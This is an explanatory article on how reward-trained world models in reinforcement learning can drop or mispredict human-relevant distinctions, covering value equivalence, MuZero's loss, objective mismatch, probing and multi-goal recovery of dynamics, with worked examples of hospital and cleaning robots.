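# Reward-shaped world models: whether they keep human concepts, and what that means for interpreting and auditing AI agents

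## What a world model is and why its training signal matters

A world model is the part of an agent that predicts how the environment will change when the agent acts. A chess program that works out the position after a candidate move has one, and so does a warehouse robot that predicts where a box will land when its gripper opens. In some agents, the model is a separate component that a planner uses before each action. In others, it is implicit in a network that maps sensory input directly to actions, and whatever the network has learned about the environment is stored in the same weights that determine its actions.

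Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) finds it applied to predictive dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators, and defines it broadly as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. A video model that predicts the next frame without information about anyone's actions meets this definition but not the narrower one above, because it cannot predict an action's effects.

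No world model is complete. In Zhu's example, a mathematical model of the atmosphere captures only the aspects of the air that bear on forecasting the weather. A meteorologist chooses what that model leaves out, but what a learned model leaves out depends mostly on the training signal, the quantity used to score and adjust the network during training. An engineer can score a model on how well it predicts what the agent will observe next, or only on how well it helps the agent earn reward. A capable agent trained in the second way may not represent the things people care about, or may represent them wrongly. Either problem would make it harder to interpret the agent, give it instructions in human terms or audit its conduct.

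### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error at earning a numerical reward. This section uses an invented example, a robot that delivers medicines in a hospital, to explain the terms.

The state, $s_t$, is the whole situation at time $t$. It includes the positions of the robot and of every person in the building, the charge in the battery, which doors are locked, the colour of the walls, and whether the patient standing in the corridor is frightened. The action, $a_t$, is what the robot does next, and the environment responds by moving to a new state:

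$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The symbol $\sim$ means "drawn from" and is used because the same action in the same state can have different outcomes. The robot receives an observation, $o_t$, such as a camera image, which shows only part of the state. It therefore has to rely on its history, $h_t$, the record of everything it has observed and done so far.

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks actions, written $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$. Reward is the number the agent receives at each step, $r_t = r(s_t, a_t)$. Designers decide what goes into it. Zhu says a robot's reward could include task success, execution time, energy consumption and safety, and that choosing them is itself an engineering problem. Suppose the hospital's engineers give one point for each delivery and subtract a little for electricity use. The patient's fear then affects the reward only if it changes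 the number of deliveries or the amount of electricity used.

Value is the total future reward that the agent can expect from a state if it follows a given policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its full amount, and one a hundred steps away for less than 0.003 per cent. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away still counts for about 37 per cent. The discount therefore affects what a model has to get right, because consequences far beyond the effective horizon barely change the value.

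Value also leaves out most details. Two corridors may differ in almost everything a visitor would notice and still have the same value, as long as they lead to the same deliveries and electricity use.

### Predicting observations and predicting reward

*Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, an essay from the AI-safety community, describes the first kind of training in a sentence: the model predicts something, the training process compares the prediction with what happens, and gradient descent improves the model. Gradient descent is the standard procedure of nudging a network's weights in whichever direction reduces its error. For an agent that acts, a typical error to reduce is

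$$L_{\text{obs}} = -\log p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

which is large when the model, with weights $\theta$, gave a low probability to the observation that came next.

Dreamer, a line of systems from Danijar Hafner and colleagues, works largely this way. Its network compresses each camera image into a short internal vector, predicts how that vector will change when the agent acts, and learns to reconstruct the image from it. The policy is then trained on imagined sequences instead of in the real environment. Dreamer's model also learns to predict reward, so the separation is not perfect, but reconstruction pushes it to keep whatever appears in the image, useful or not.

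MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, is the standard example of the other kind. It learned to play Go, chess, shogi and a large set of Atari video games without being given their rules. One part of the network turns recent observations into an internal vector. Another takes that vector and a candidate move, and produces the next vector and a predicted reward. A third reads off a value and a set of promising moves. MuZero plans by searching through sequences of these imagined steps. During training, its predicted rewards have to match the rewards that the game gave, its values have to match how the game later went, and its suggested moves have to match the ones that the search came to prefer. In simplified form, over $k$ imagined steps,

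$$L_{\text{reward}} = \sum_k \left[(\hat r_k - r_k)^2 + (\hat v_k - v_k)^2\right] + \text{a term for the moves}$$

where the hats mark the network's predictions. No term in this sum asks for the board or the screen back. If the internal vector dropped a feature of the screen that had no bearing on reward, value or the choice of move, the error would stay the same. Researchers call a model value-equivalent when it gives the same value calculations as the true environment for a stated set of policies and value functions, however little else the two have in common.

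In the hospital, every mistake about the paint on the walls adds to the loss of a model trained on images, but not to that of a model trained on reward. Predicting images is probably the safer route to human concepts in many cases, but the image loss weights things by how much of the picture they fill. A freshly painted wall takes up half the frame, while a frightened face at the end of a corridor is a few dozen pixels, so a model could blur the face with little increase in loss. Neither training signal labels fear, so a model learns the concept if it helps to predict whatever the model is trained on, whether pixels or reward.

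Many current systems combine the two. Zhu describes large language models as learning first to predict the next token of internet-scale text, which is full of descriptions of events, actions and their consequences, and then going through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The term "reward-shaped world model" fits a model shaped wholly or mainly by reward, value or success at tasks. A language model trained on a great deal of text and then given a modest amount of reinforcement learning is at most a partial case.

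### Latent states, ontologies and concepts

A network's latent state is the internal vector that summarises its situation. Zhu writes it as $z_t = \phi(h_t)$, where the encoder $\phi$ maps the history $h_t$ to a list of unlabelled numbers. Nothing in the training of Dreamer or MuZero assigns any particular entry to battery charge or the position of a queen, and a single quantity may be spread over hundreds of entries.

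A distinction is a difference between two states of the world that also appears in the latent state. If the robot's latent state is the same whether or not the patient is frightened, all else being equal, the model has merged the two situations. No computation on that latent state can separate them, whether the agent's planner or an outside investigator runs it.

An ontology is the set of objects, properties and categories a model uses to describe the world. A nurse's description of the corridor contains patients, trolleys, moods and emergencies. A physicist could describe the same corridor as particles and fields, and a delivery robot might do well with regions of floor, each with an expected delay. All three descriptions could be useful to their users even if there were no simple way to translate between them. Without a translation, it is harder to specify goals as well as to understand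 the model, because an agent that evaluates outcomes through its model can only pursue goals that can be expressed in that model. "Keep the patients calm" picks out a set of situations in the nurse's ontology. In an ontology of floor regions and delays, it has no settled meaning until someone works out which regions and delays, if any, correspond to a calm patient.

The claim that a network represents a concept can be weak or strong. The weak claim is that some function of the latent state tracks whether the concept applies. Researchers test this by training a probe, a small model that tries to predict a given quantity from the latent states of a frozen network. The strong claim is that the network also uses this information, so that changing that part of the latent state would change what the agent predicts or does. A successful probe supports only the weak claim, because a network can carry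 information that plays no part in its decisions.

### Two robots

An early statement of the problem appeared in March 2015 on LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI. In *New(ish) AI control ideas*, Stuart Armstrong (2015) announced a series of short posts on how to make AI systems safe. Their common thread was that if you want something, you have to define it and then code it, rather than assume that it will come for free through some other approach. A commenter on one of the posts, published later that month, asked whether a concept of happiness would come for free.

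The commenter imagined two robots, one built to make people happy and the other to make itself smarter. The first robot has to be able to find happiness in its world model, or it has no target, but the second has no such need. If engineers installed the second robot's world model in the first, the first robot would have to look for happiness among concepts that were formed for a different purpose and may not include it.

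This assumes that the two robots would have ended up with different models. The commenter argued that they would, even though both live in the same world and both do better by understanding it, because real agents have limited time to think. A finished prediction is far more useful than a better one that is still being computed, so it makes sense to use lossy models, which discard detail to produce an answer in time. Every such model is inaccurate somewhere, and the agent chooses which inaccuracies to accept by expected value. How much a given error matters depends on what the agent is trying to achieve, so agents with different preferences will choose different ways of predicting the future. The commenter argued that this holds even for agents locked into the same ontology, because they can still differ in everything the ontology leaves open.

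In an example with invented figures, a robot can use one of two models that differ only in how they treat mood. The detailed model tracks each person's mood, which takes 3 units of computation, while the crude model assumes that everyone has an average mood. For the happiness robot, mistakes about mood cause a loss of 10 units, so the detailed model gives a net gain of 7. For the self-improving robot, those mistakes cause no loss, so the detailed model gives a net loss of 3. Both robots may have mood in their ontology, but only the happiness robot has reason to predict it well.

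The following month, the forum user Manfred examined the same trade-off at more length. *Limited agents need approximate induction* (Manfred, 2015) proposed that an agent should weigh a model's accuracy, measured in expected utility, against the time and energy that its predictions take. He first tried to estimate accuracy from how much information a model discards, but found that this does not work because it also matters which information is discarded. For example, a small difference in starting conditions can greatly change a hurricane's route, so a model may discard very little and still be badly wrong about where the storm lands. Another user, jacob_cannell, replied that trying to predict all of one's observations tends to waste computation on features of little use to the task, and that supervised learning, where it applies, makes better use of a network's limited capacity. An engineer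 could take this as a recommendation, but it also describes how a concept that people care about could drop out of a model without anyone deciding to remove it.

The argument that modelling useless distinctions wastes resources gives a reason why they can disappear, but it does not guarantee that they will. The argument is informal, and its author admitted that it is hard to quantify. It also assumes an agent that compares several models, understands how uncertain each one is, and picks the one that is most useful for the resources it needs. Gradient descent does not make this comparison. It reduces error on the training data, and a useless distinction may survive because the network had spare capacity or because the distinction was learned along with something useful.

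The second robot may also have reason to predict human behaviour, at least where that behaviour affects its plans. A machine that wants to become smarter may need chips that people make and electricity that people supply, and people may be able to switch it off. Someone in the thread raised a related objection, that a model of human behaviour ought to survive a change of ontology. The example does not settle whether a model built to predict what people will do must also contain how happy they are.

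### Presence, accuracy and access

The worry about the two robots involves three separate questions. They are easy to confuse because people ordinarily ask all of them as "does it know?", but they have different answers and need different evidence.

The first question is whether the distinction is present in the latent state. A property $c$, such as a patient's being frightened, is present if there is some function $f$ for which $f(z_t)$ matches $c(s_t)$ across the situations of interest. The second question is whether the model predicts the property correctly. When the model is run forward several steps under a planned series of actions, the fear it predicts should match the fear the patient would actually feel. The third question is whether people can find the property, which means identifying $f$ and having good grounds to trust it in cases where they cannot check the answer themselves.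 This last task is called ontology identification when it starts from a concept stated in human terms.

The hospital robot's model could represent a patient's fear without predicting its effects accurately. Suppose its latent state separates frightened patients from calm ones, because frightened patients sometimes block the corridor, but the model predicts that a frightened patient will always settle down within seconds. If the robot takes the other corridor whenever it meets a frightened patient, this mistake never makes it miss a delivery, so training on reward doesn't correct it. Such a model is wrong outside its goals, meaning that its errors don't reduce the robot's reward. The robot has no intent to deceive, but even a faithful report of the model's predictions would mislead a nurse who relied on it.

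Findability can also fail in a way that is harder to notice. The latent state might contain only an expected delay, which rises equally for a frightened patient, a wet floor and an abandoned trolley. If investigators train a probe for fear on recordings in which fear was the only cause of delay, the probe will score well, but it will also detect fear when a trolley blocks the corridor. The investigators will think they have found a representation of fear when they have found one of expected delay, which coincided with fear in their data.

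The fix depends on which of these has gone wrong. Better interpretability tools help when the model has the information but people have not yet found it. If the model has merged two situations, these tools cannot recover the distinction, which has to come from different training or another source, such as a sensor or a nurse. If the model keeps the distinction but predicts it badly, the robot needs experience of the situations it has so far been able to avoid.

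## How reward decides which distinctions a model keeps

Suppose a cleaning robot works in a room with a vase and earns 1 point each time it leaves the floor clean. If it works fast, it cleans the floor with probability 0.9 and leaves the vase intact with probability 0.5. If it works slowly, those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.99. This invented example shows how a false model can survive training on reward.

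The robot plans with a model that has the right probabilities for the floor but predicts that the vase always survives. In this model, working fast has a value of 0.9 and working slowly a value of 0.8. Those are also the true values, so the robot works fast, which maximizes its expected reward. It could clean the room ten thousand times and break the vase about half the time, and its predicted rewards would still match its actual rewards on average.

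Now suppose the owner adds a point for an intact vase, and the robot plans for the new reward with its old model.

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean floor | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| True chance of an intact vase | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Chance of an intact vase in the false model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True value when both pay | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Value in the false model when both pay | 1.90 | 1.80 |

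The robot should now work slowly, but it works fast because speed carries no risk to the vase in its model. As a result, it loses 0.39 points per job.

With a smaller reward for the vase, the model's values can be wrong while the robot's choices are still right. If an intact vase earns $w$ points, the true values are $0.9 + 0.5w$ for fast work and $0.8 + 0.99w$ for slow work, so slow work is better once $w$ exceeds about 0.2. The false model values fast work 0.1 higher than slow work whatever $w$ is. At $w = 0.1$, the robot is right to work fast, although its model overstates the value of doing so by 0.05. Training on value could reveal that error, but watching only the robot's choices would not.

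Training on observations would penalise the mistake from the start. A model that gives the vase a 99 per cent chance of surviving, regardless of how the robot works, has an average log loss on the vase of 2.31 per fast job, against 0.69 for a model that gives the true probability of one half. The reward for clean floors does not affect either loss.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), gave a general definition of when a false model is as good as the truth for planning. It rests on the Bellman update, the basic step of many planning methods. The update starts with a function $v$ that assigns a number to every state, which can be a rough guess at how good each state is, and revises it by looking one step ahead:

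$$(T_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; s' \sim p}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

Each update sets a state's value estimate to the expected immediate reward under policy $\pi$ plus the expected discounted old estimate for the next state. With repeated updates, any starting guess converges to the policy's true value function, $V^\pi$.

A learned model has its own rewards $\tilde r$ and its own transition probabilities $\tilde p$, and putting these into the formula gives the model's version of the update, $\tilde T_\pi$. Let $\Pi$ be a set of policies and $\mathcal{V}$ a set of functions. The model is value-equivalent to the environment with respect to these sets if

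$$\tilde T_\pi v = T_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

The definition does not compare $\tilde p$ with $p$ directly. It compares only the averages that a planner would compute from them.

In the cleaning example, the policies are "always fast" and "always slow". Let $v_{\text{floor}}$ be 1 in states with a clean floor and 0 in all others. In both the real room and the false model, its expected value is 0.9 after fast work and 0.8 after slow work, so the false model is value-equivalent with respect to these policies and this function. Let $v_{\text{vase}}$ be 1 in states with an intact vase and 0 in all others. Its expected value after fast work is 0.5 in the real room but 1 in the false model, so adding $v_{\text{vase}}$ to the set of functions rules the false model out.

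The same thing happens in general. Write $\mathcal{M}(\Pi, \mathcal{V})$ for the class of all models that are value-equivalent for the two sets. If $\Pi' \subseteq \Pi$ and $\mathcal{V}' \subseteq \mathcal{V}$, then

$$\mathcal{M}(\Pi, \mathcal{V}) \subseteq \mathcal{M}(\Pi', \mathcal{V}')$$

Each additional policy or function adds equations that a model must satisfy, so the class can only shrink or stay the same. The true model satisfies every equation, so it always belongs to the class if the agent can represent it. When all possible policies and functions are included, only the true model remains.

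Grimm and colleagues also worked out how quickly the class can shrink when there are finitely many states and actions and the agent already knows the rewards. With $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions, the dimension of the class, roughly the number of transition probabilities that remain free, is at most

$$|S|\,(|S||A| - mk)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. A world with 10 states and 2 actions has a table of 200 transition probabilities, of which 180 are free because each row must sum to 1. Two policies, one always taking the first action and the other always the second, together with 5 independent functions, leave at most 100. Ten functions leave none. The number of policies needed is therefore only the number of actions, but the number of functions is the number of states, which is astronomical for a room seen through a camera.

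A new function shrinks the class only if it isn't a combination of functions already in the set. Including vases in the reward therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will be accurate about them. Suppose the set contains only the sum $v_{\text{floor}} + v_{\text{vase}}$, which corresponds to the owner's new reward. A model that swapped the floor and vase probabilities would predict that fast work cleans the floor half the time and spares the vase nine times in ten. Its totals would be 1.4 for fast work and 1.79 for slow work. Both totals are correct, but all four probabilities are wrong. To rule this model out, training has to score the floor and the vase separately, or combine them in at least two different ways.

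### Proper value equivalence

Arbitrary functions of the state are a demanding standard, because most of them aren't the value function of any policy. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, in *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), therefore defined a looser relation. A model is proper value-equivalent to the environment with respect to a set of policies if it gives each of them its true value function:

$$\tilde V^\pi = V^\pi \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi$$

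This definition comes from applying the Bellman update $k$ times instead of once and letting $k$ go to infinity. The starting function then no longer matters, so only the policies have to be specified.

This class includes models other than the true one even when $\Pi$ contains every possible policy. Suppose the state splits into two parts, $s = (x, y)$, and the value of every policy depends on $x$ alone. A model can then have any dynamics for $y$ and still be proper value-equivalent. In the cleaning example, $x$ is the condition of the floor and $y$ is the condition of the vase. If the vase has no effect on cleaning, a model in which vases never break can still be proper value-equivalent.

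Adding more ways of cleaning wouldn't correct it, because their values are all totals of the same reward, which doesn't depend on the vase. A different reward could correct it, so training on several goals may recover dynamics that a single goal doesn't constrain.

Such a model can also get relevant features wrong. Grimm and colleagues trained models on Four Rooms, a grid world in which an agent walks between connected rooms. One proper value-equivalent model simulated trajectories with many diagonal moves, which the real grid does not allow. The agent's position affects its reward, but the errors balanced out. Errors can easily cancel for a single policy. If a step really leads to a square worth 5, the model can replace it with an even chance of reaching a square worth 4 or one worth 6. With more policies, the same errors have to cancel for all of them at once, which is harder but evidently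 possible.

If a model of this class gives the correct value for every deterministic policy (one that always picks the same action in a given state), any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the real environment, despite these errors. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that the model's dynamics are accurate. The guarantee covers only the reward used to define those values and can fail under a different one, as in the vase example.

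### MuZero's loss, term by term

MuZero, the game-playing system from the previous section, is the best-known agent whose training resembles these definitions. The full loss that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, used is, in slightly changed notation,

$$\ell_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\ell^r(r_{t+k}, \hat r_k) + \ell^v(G_{t+k}, \hat v_k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, \hat p_k)\right] + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

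Here $K$ is the number of imagined steps, which is 5 in the paper. Hats mark the network's predictions from its latent state after $k$ of those steps.

In Atari, the target for the reward term, $\ell^r$, is the points scored at each step. In chess, shogi and Go, the reward comes only at the end of the game and is 1, 0 or −1 for a win, draw or loss.

The target $G$ for the value term, $\ell^v$, is the final result in board games. In Atari, it is the discounted sum of the next several rewards plus an estimate of all later rewards. MuZero's own search produces that estimate, so the target depends partly on the model it is used to train.

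The policy term, $\ell^p$, compares the suggested moves, $\hat p_k$, with the search's choices, $\pi_{t+k}$. It can preserve a distinction that the value term would lose, because two positions may be equally good for the player but call for different moves. A model that gave both positions the same latent state would do badly on this term.

The last term, $c\,\|\theta\|^2$, is a small penalty on the squares of the network's weights and uses no information from the game. It pulls every weight towards zero, which puts slight pressure on the network to drop distinctions that don't help with the other terms.

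The full loss, like the simplified version in the previous section, never compares a prediction with the next observation. Each imagined sequence takes screens or boards as input only at its first step. Later observations affect training indirectly, because the searches that supply later targets start from them. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, the function that moves the latent state forward has no explicit target of its own. Any latent state is acceptable if the right rewards, values and moves can be read from it. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". It still matched the playing strength of AlphaZero, an earlier system that had the actual rules of the board games.

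Grimm and colleagues showed in 2021 that minimising MuZero's loss also minimises an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence. Their derivation simplifies the loss and assumes that errors in value are reasonably smooth across states. More importantly, it covers only the policy MuZero is currently following, whereas the guarantee of optimal planning requires covering all deterministic policies. They tried to narrow this gap by storing some of the agent's past policies and training the model to predict their values too. This gave a small improvement across 57 Atari games. The theory therefore gives little assurance about how well MuZero's model evaluates policies unlike its own. Later researchers have measured this directly.

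### Merging two states and predicting one falsely

The cleaning robot's model can be wrong about the vase in two ways. It might merge rooms with intact and broken vases by giving them the same latent state. Or it might give them different states when the robot observes them, but predict an intact vase after every cleaning job. As long as reward depends only on the floor, the robot earns the same reward with either model.

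An investigator could tell the two models apart with a probe for whether the vase is broken. In the model that merges the intact and broken states, the probe fails on every latent state. In the model that predicts falsely, the probe correctly detects a broken vase in latent states computed from the camera, but it always indicates an intact vase in the latent states that the model predicts will follow fast work. A probe's good score on present observations is therefore no evidence about the model's predictions.

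Value equivalence is mostly about false predictions. It takes the description of the state as given and specifies which transitions between states are acceptable. The 2021 paper *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives the basic case, in which the real next state is $s'$, the model predicts $s''$, and the two have the same value. Likelihood training, which rewards a model for giving high probability to what happened, penalises this prediction, while value-aware training treats it as correct.

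The closest standard idea to merging is bisimulation, which groups states that give the same immediate rewards and lead to the same groups with the same probabilities. If nothing about the vase affects the floor, a room with an intact vase and one with a broken vase belong in the same group. But if shards from the broken vase jam the robot's brushes on its next visit, the two rooms lead to different rewards and belong in different groups. Registering the breakage then helps the model predict reward, though it may register it only as "brushes likely to jam", a category that would also include spilled gravel.

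Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, similarly separates the two faults, noting that a state can contain a variable that the model advances incorrectly. The experiments, which concern what the state contains, used a model similar to Dreamer and images that encoded four hidden quantities alongside a visually dominant distraction. When the model had to predict one scalar value, a simple probe recovered little of the four quantities from its latent state ($R^2 = 0.10$, where 1 would be perfect). When it had to predict all four, the figure rose to 0.765. The number of quantities the probe could recover rose from one to four along with the number of independent predictions, even though the training loss was still a single number.

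This is consistent with the swapped probabilities above, where one total could not determine two quantities. Which distinctions a model keeps depends on how many independent quantities the reward signal requires it to predict. However, the result comes from an artificial environment with linear targets, and it applies only to quantities the model hasn't already learned another way. If a quantity was visible in every frame, learning to reconstruct the image was enough to put it in the latent state, and a single scalar reward did no harm.

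### Indifference and limited capacity

So far, the true model of the vase and the false one have had the same loss, so the loss doesn't favour either. Which one training produces depends on the network's starting weights and on penalties such as MuZero's, and a network with spare capacity could well end up with the accurate one.

Limited capacity changes this, because accuracy about one thing then comes at the expense of another. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, called it "an overkill" to fit a full generative model when an agent will use it only for a particular decision problem. Their alternative scores a model by its error in expected value. For one state and action, and a known value function $V$, the error is

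$$\left|\sum_{s'}\left[p(s' \mid s,a) - \tilde p(s' \mid s,a)\right] V(s')\right|$$

Since the agent doesn't know the right $V$ while it is learning, the method uses the worst-case error over a set of candidate functions. Farahmand, in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (2018), later replaced the worst case with the value estimates the planner produces as it runs. In an extreme example he gives, every candidate function is constant, so all states are equally good and the error is zero however far $\tilde p$ is from $p$.

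Farahmand also explains why likelihood training often works well. The error in expected value is at most a multiple of the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of distance between distributions that likelihood training reduces. A model that predicts observations almost perfectly will therefore also get the values almost right. The case for value-aware training is strongest when no model the agent can represent is close to the truth.

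Suppose the cleaning robot's model has room for only one prediction that depends on whether the robot works fast or slowly. It can store separate fast and slow probabilities for the floor and a single probability for the vase, or the other way round. If half of its experience is fast work and half slow, the best single probability is 0.85 for the floor and 0.745 for the vase. Using a single probability adds about 0.01 to the average log loss per job for the floor, but about 0.19 for the vase, so likelihood training keeps separate probabilities for the vase. The resulting model predicts a clean floor with probability 0.85 at either speed and gives the robot no basis for choosing between fast and slow.

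Training on value when only the floor earns reward has the opposite effect. A model that stores separate figures for the floor has zero error in value, whereas one that stores them for the vase has an error of 0.05 on each action. The model that is wrong about the vase now has a strictly lower loss than the one that is right about it, but only because it is accurate about the floor. The loss is still the same whether its single figure for the vase is 0.745 or 1.

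Grimm and colleagues proved in their 2020 paper that likelihood training can miss a value-equivalent model, as it does here, even when the agent can represent one. To test the effect of capacity, they collected experience from an agent acting at random, fitted one model by likelihood and another by value equivalence, planned with each and measured the results in the real environment. They limited capacity by restricting the rank of the models' transition matrices, which is roughly the number of independent patterns of change a model can express. In Four Rooms and in Catch, a game of catching a falling object, the value-equivalent models did better throughout, and the gap was widest under the tightest limits. They also did better in most comparisons on cart-pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, where the models were neural networks.

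Likelihood-trained models have the reverse problem. Engineers train them to predict accurately, then use them to maximise a reward that played no part in the training. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this problem objective mismatch and compared 1,000 models of cart-pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot. On data from expert runs, models with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward. The relationship broke down on data that covered the whole range of states, where much of the measured accuracy was irrelevant to the task.

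In another test, they took a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for small changes to its last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, that would make it worse for choosing actions. The altered model earned 98, although its likelihood was slightly better than before. It had lost accuracy in the few places where accuracy affected the outcome, and this loss had little effect on the likelihood.

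Lambert and colleagues proposed giving more weight during training to situations close to the best trajectory, arguing that a model's capacity is most useful there. This improved learning from small datasets, but it requires knowing the best trajectory in advance. It also keeps different distinctions than value-aware training does. A robot trained this way would learn about a vase beside its usual route, because its model has to predict everything in the states it passes through. Value-aware training would leave out the vase even if the robot passed it every day.

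Value-aware losses have often performed worse in practice than expected. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that existing approaches did not perform well with complex deep networks, and tries to explain why. It proposes keeping the usual squared error in next-state prediction, but weighting the error in each part of the state by how sensitive the estimated value is to that part. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) still described the best way to learn a model as unresolved. The capacity argument is mathematically sound and small experiments support it, but it doesn't show that large reward-trained networks always discard information irrelevant to reward. It probably matters most where the environment is much more complex than the network, as is usually the case outside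 games.

Engineers often have good reason to accept the resulting errors. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) observes that objective mismatch is often acceptable for an agent with a single task but becomes critical to address when the environment changes. The cleaning robot's model, for example, was adequate until the owner changed the reward to include vases.

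### Why "deliberately wrong" does not mean lying

Such a model could be called deliberately wrong, in that engineers who train on value choose a loss that allows certain errors and, when capacity is short, trades them for accuracy elsewhere. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls the result a "task-relevant misspecification", a model that is correct about value even when it is wrong about the full range of observations.

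A speaker lies only if they believe something other than what they say. The cleaning robot has no other, more accurate estimate of the vase's chances, and its planner uses the same false prediction that an investigator would read out. Its behaviour after the change in reward shows this. If the robot were hiding an accurate estimate, it would start working slowly as soon as intact vases earned reward, because it would gain 0.39 points per job. Instead, it keeps working fast. The test isn't conclusive for a real network, which might hold accurate information that its planner doesn't use. But if the false prediction is the only one the network has, training it to be honest would not change its answer about the vase.

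## Why training on many goals can force an accurate model

The cleaning robot can keep its false model of the vase because its only goal is a clean floor. Few capable agents have only one goal. A household robot that takes instructions might clean the floor one day, carry the vase to another room the next and pack everything into boxes a week later, and a model in which vases never break would soon make it fail. The main argument against expecting a capable agent's model to be badly wrong is that, if the agent does well at many goals, most errors in its model would hurt its performance on at least one of them.

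Researchers have proved two versions of this argument. One uses the values an agent assigns to its actions under many different rewards, and the other uses only its choices. In both, if the agent is competent at enough goals, its values or choices reveal how the environment works, even if nobody trained it to predict what happens next. How much reassurance this gives about human concepts depends on which goals the theorems require.

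### Three rewards and four outcomes

A fast cleaning job can end in four ways. Suppose these are their probabilities:

| | Vase intact | Vase broken |
|---|---|---|
| Floor clean | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Floor dirty | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The totals are the same as before, 0.9 for a clean floor and 0.5 for an intact vase, but the table also shows how the two outcomes are related. The robot sometimes skips the corner where the vase stands, so the vase survives more often when the floor stays dirty.

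Suppose the robot has learned the correct value of fast work under three rewards, which pay 1 point for a clean floor, for an intact vase, and for both at once. Writing $c$ and $d$ for clean and dirty, and $i$ and $b$ for intact and broken, the four probabilities must satisfy

$$
\begin{aligned}
p_{ci} + p_{cb} + p_{di} + p_{db} &= 1 \\
p_{ci} + p_{cb} &= 0.9 \quad \text{(clean)} \\
p_{ci} + p_{di} &= 0.5 \quad \text{(intact)} \\
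p_{ci} &= 0.42 \quad \text{(both)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Four independent equations in four unknowns have one solution, which is the table above.

With the reward for "clean" alone, only the first two equations remain. They fix the row totals at 0.9 and 0.1 but not how each row splits, so the vase's chance of surviving could be anything from 0 to 1. Adding the reward for "intact" also fixes the column totals. Even then, the chance of a clean floor and an intact vase together could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.5, so the robot could be right about each separately but wrong about how often it achieves both.

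The reward for "both" settles this. The sum of the first two rewards would not, because it adds no new equation.

### One equation per goal

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, showed that the same counting works for tasks with many steps. They study goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which a single agent trains on many reward functions and receives the current goal as an input. Many such agents learn Q-values. The Q-value $Q(s,a,g)$ is the total discounted reward that the agent expects under goal $g$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. If the Q-values are exact, they satisfy

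$$Q(s,a,g) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, M_g(s'), \qquad M_g(s') = r_g(s') + \gamma V_g(s')$$

Here $M_g(s')$ is the value of arriving in state $s'$ under goal $g$, which is the reward for arriving plus the discounted value of continuing from there. An investigator who has the agent's Q-values, policy and reward functions can calculate every $M_g(s')$, so the only unknowns are the next-state probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$. These probabilities are the same for all goals, and each goal contributes one linear equation. Letcher and colleagues take the Q-values as given and solve for the probabilities, the reverse of ordinary Q-learning, which solves for the Q-values in a fixed environment.

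The number of goals that suffices depends on how unpredictable the environment is:

| Environment with finitely many states | Goals that suffice |
|---|---|
| An action can lead to any state, with any probabilities | As many as there are states |
| An action has at most $N$ possible next states, and the investigator knows which | $N - 1$ |
| An action has at most $N$ possible next states, and the investigator does not know which | $2N - 1$ |
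| Each action has one certain result | 1 |

The cleaning job has four known outcomes and needs three goals. If the investigator knew that only four of the house's many states could follow a job, but not which four, seven goals would be enough. A room described by 20 yes-or-no features has 1,048,576 states, but 15 goals are enough if each action has at most 16 possible results and the investigator knows what they are.

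These counts hold for "generic" rewards, meaning all reward functions except a set of measure zero. If every state's reward under each goal were a random real number, the counts would suffice with probability 1. Designers rarely choose rewards like that. A common choice is a sparse reward, which is 1 at a target and 0 everywhere else. In a maze where moves always succeed, the best achievable value of a cell is then $\gamma^d$, where $d$ depends only on the cell's distance from the target. Two cells at the same distance have the same value, so you can't tell from a move's Q-value which of them it leads to.

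Dense rewards, which vary from state to state, break these ties. Letcher and colleagues proved that a single reward that falls off smoothly with distance from a target is enough to determine a deterministic environment, for almost every position of the target. They also proved that a single reward with random noise added is enough, whatever the original reward. Sparse rewards can also determine the environment, but in general this takes one for each state.

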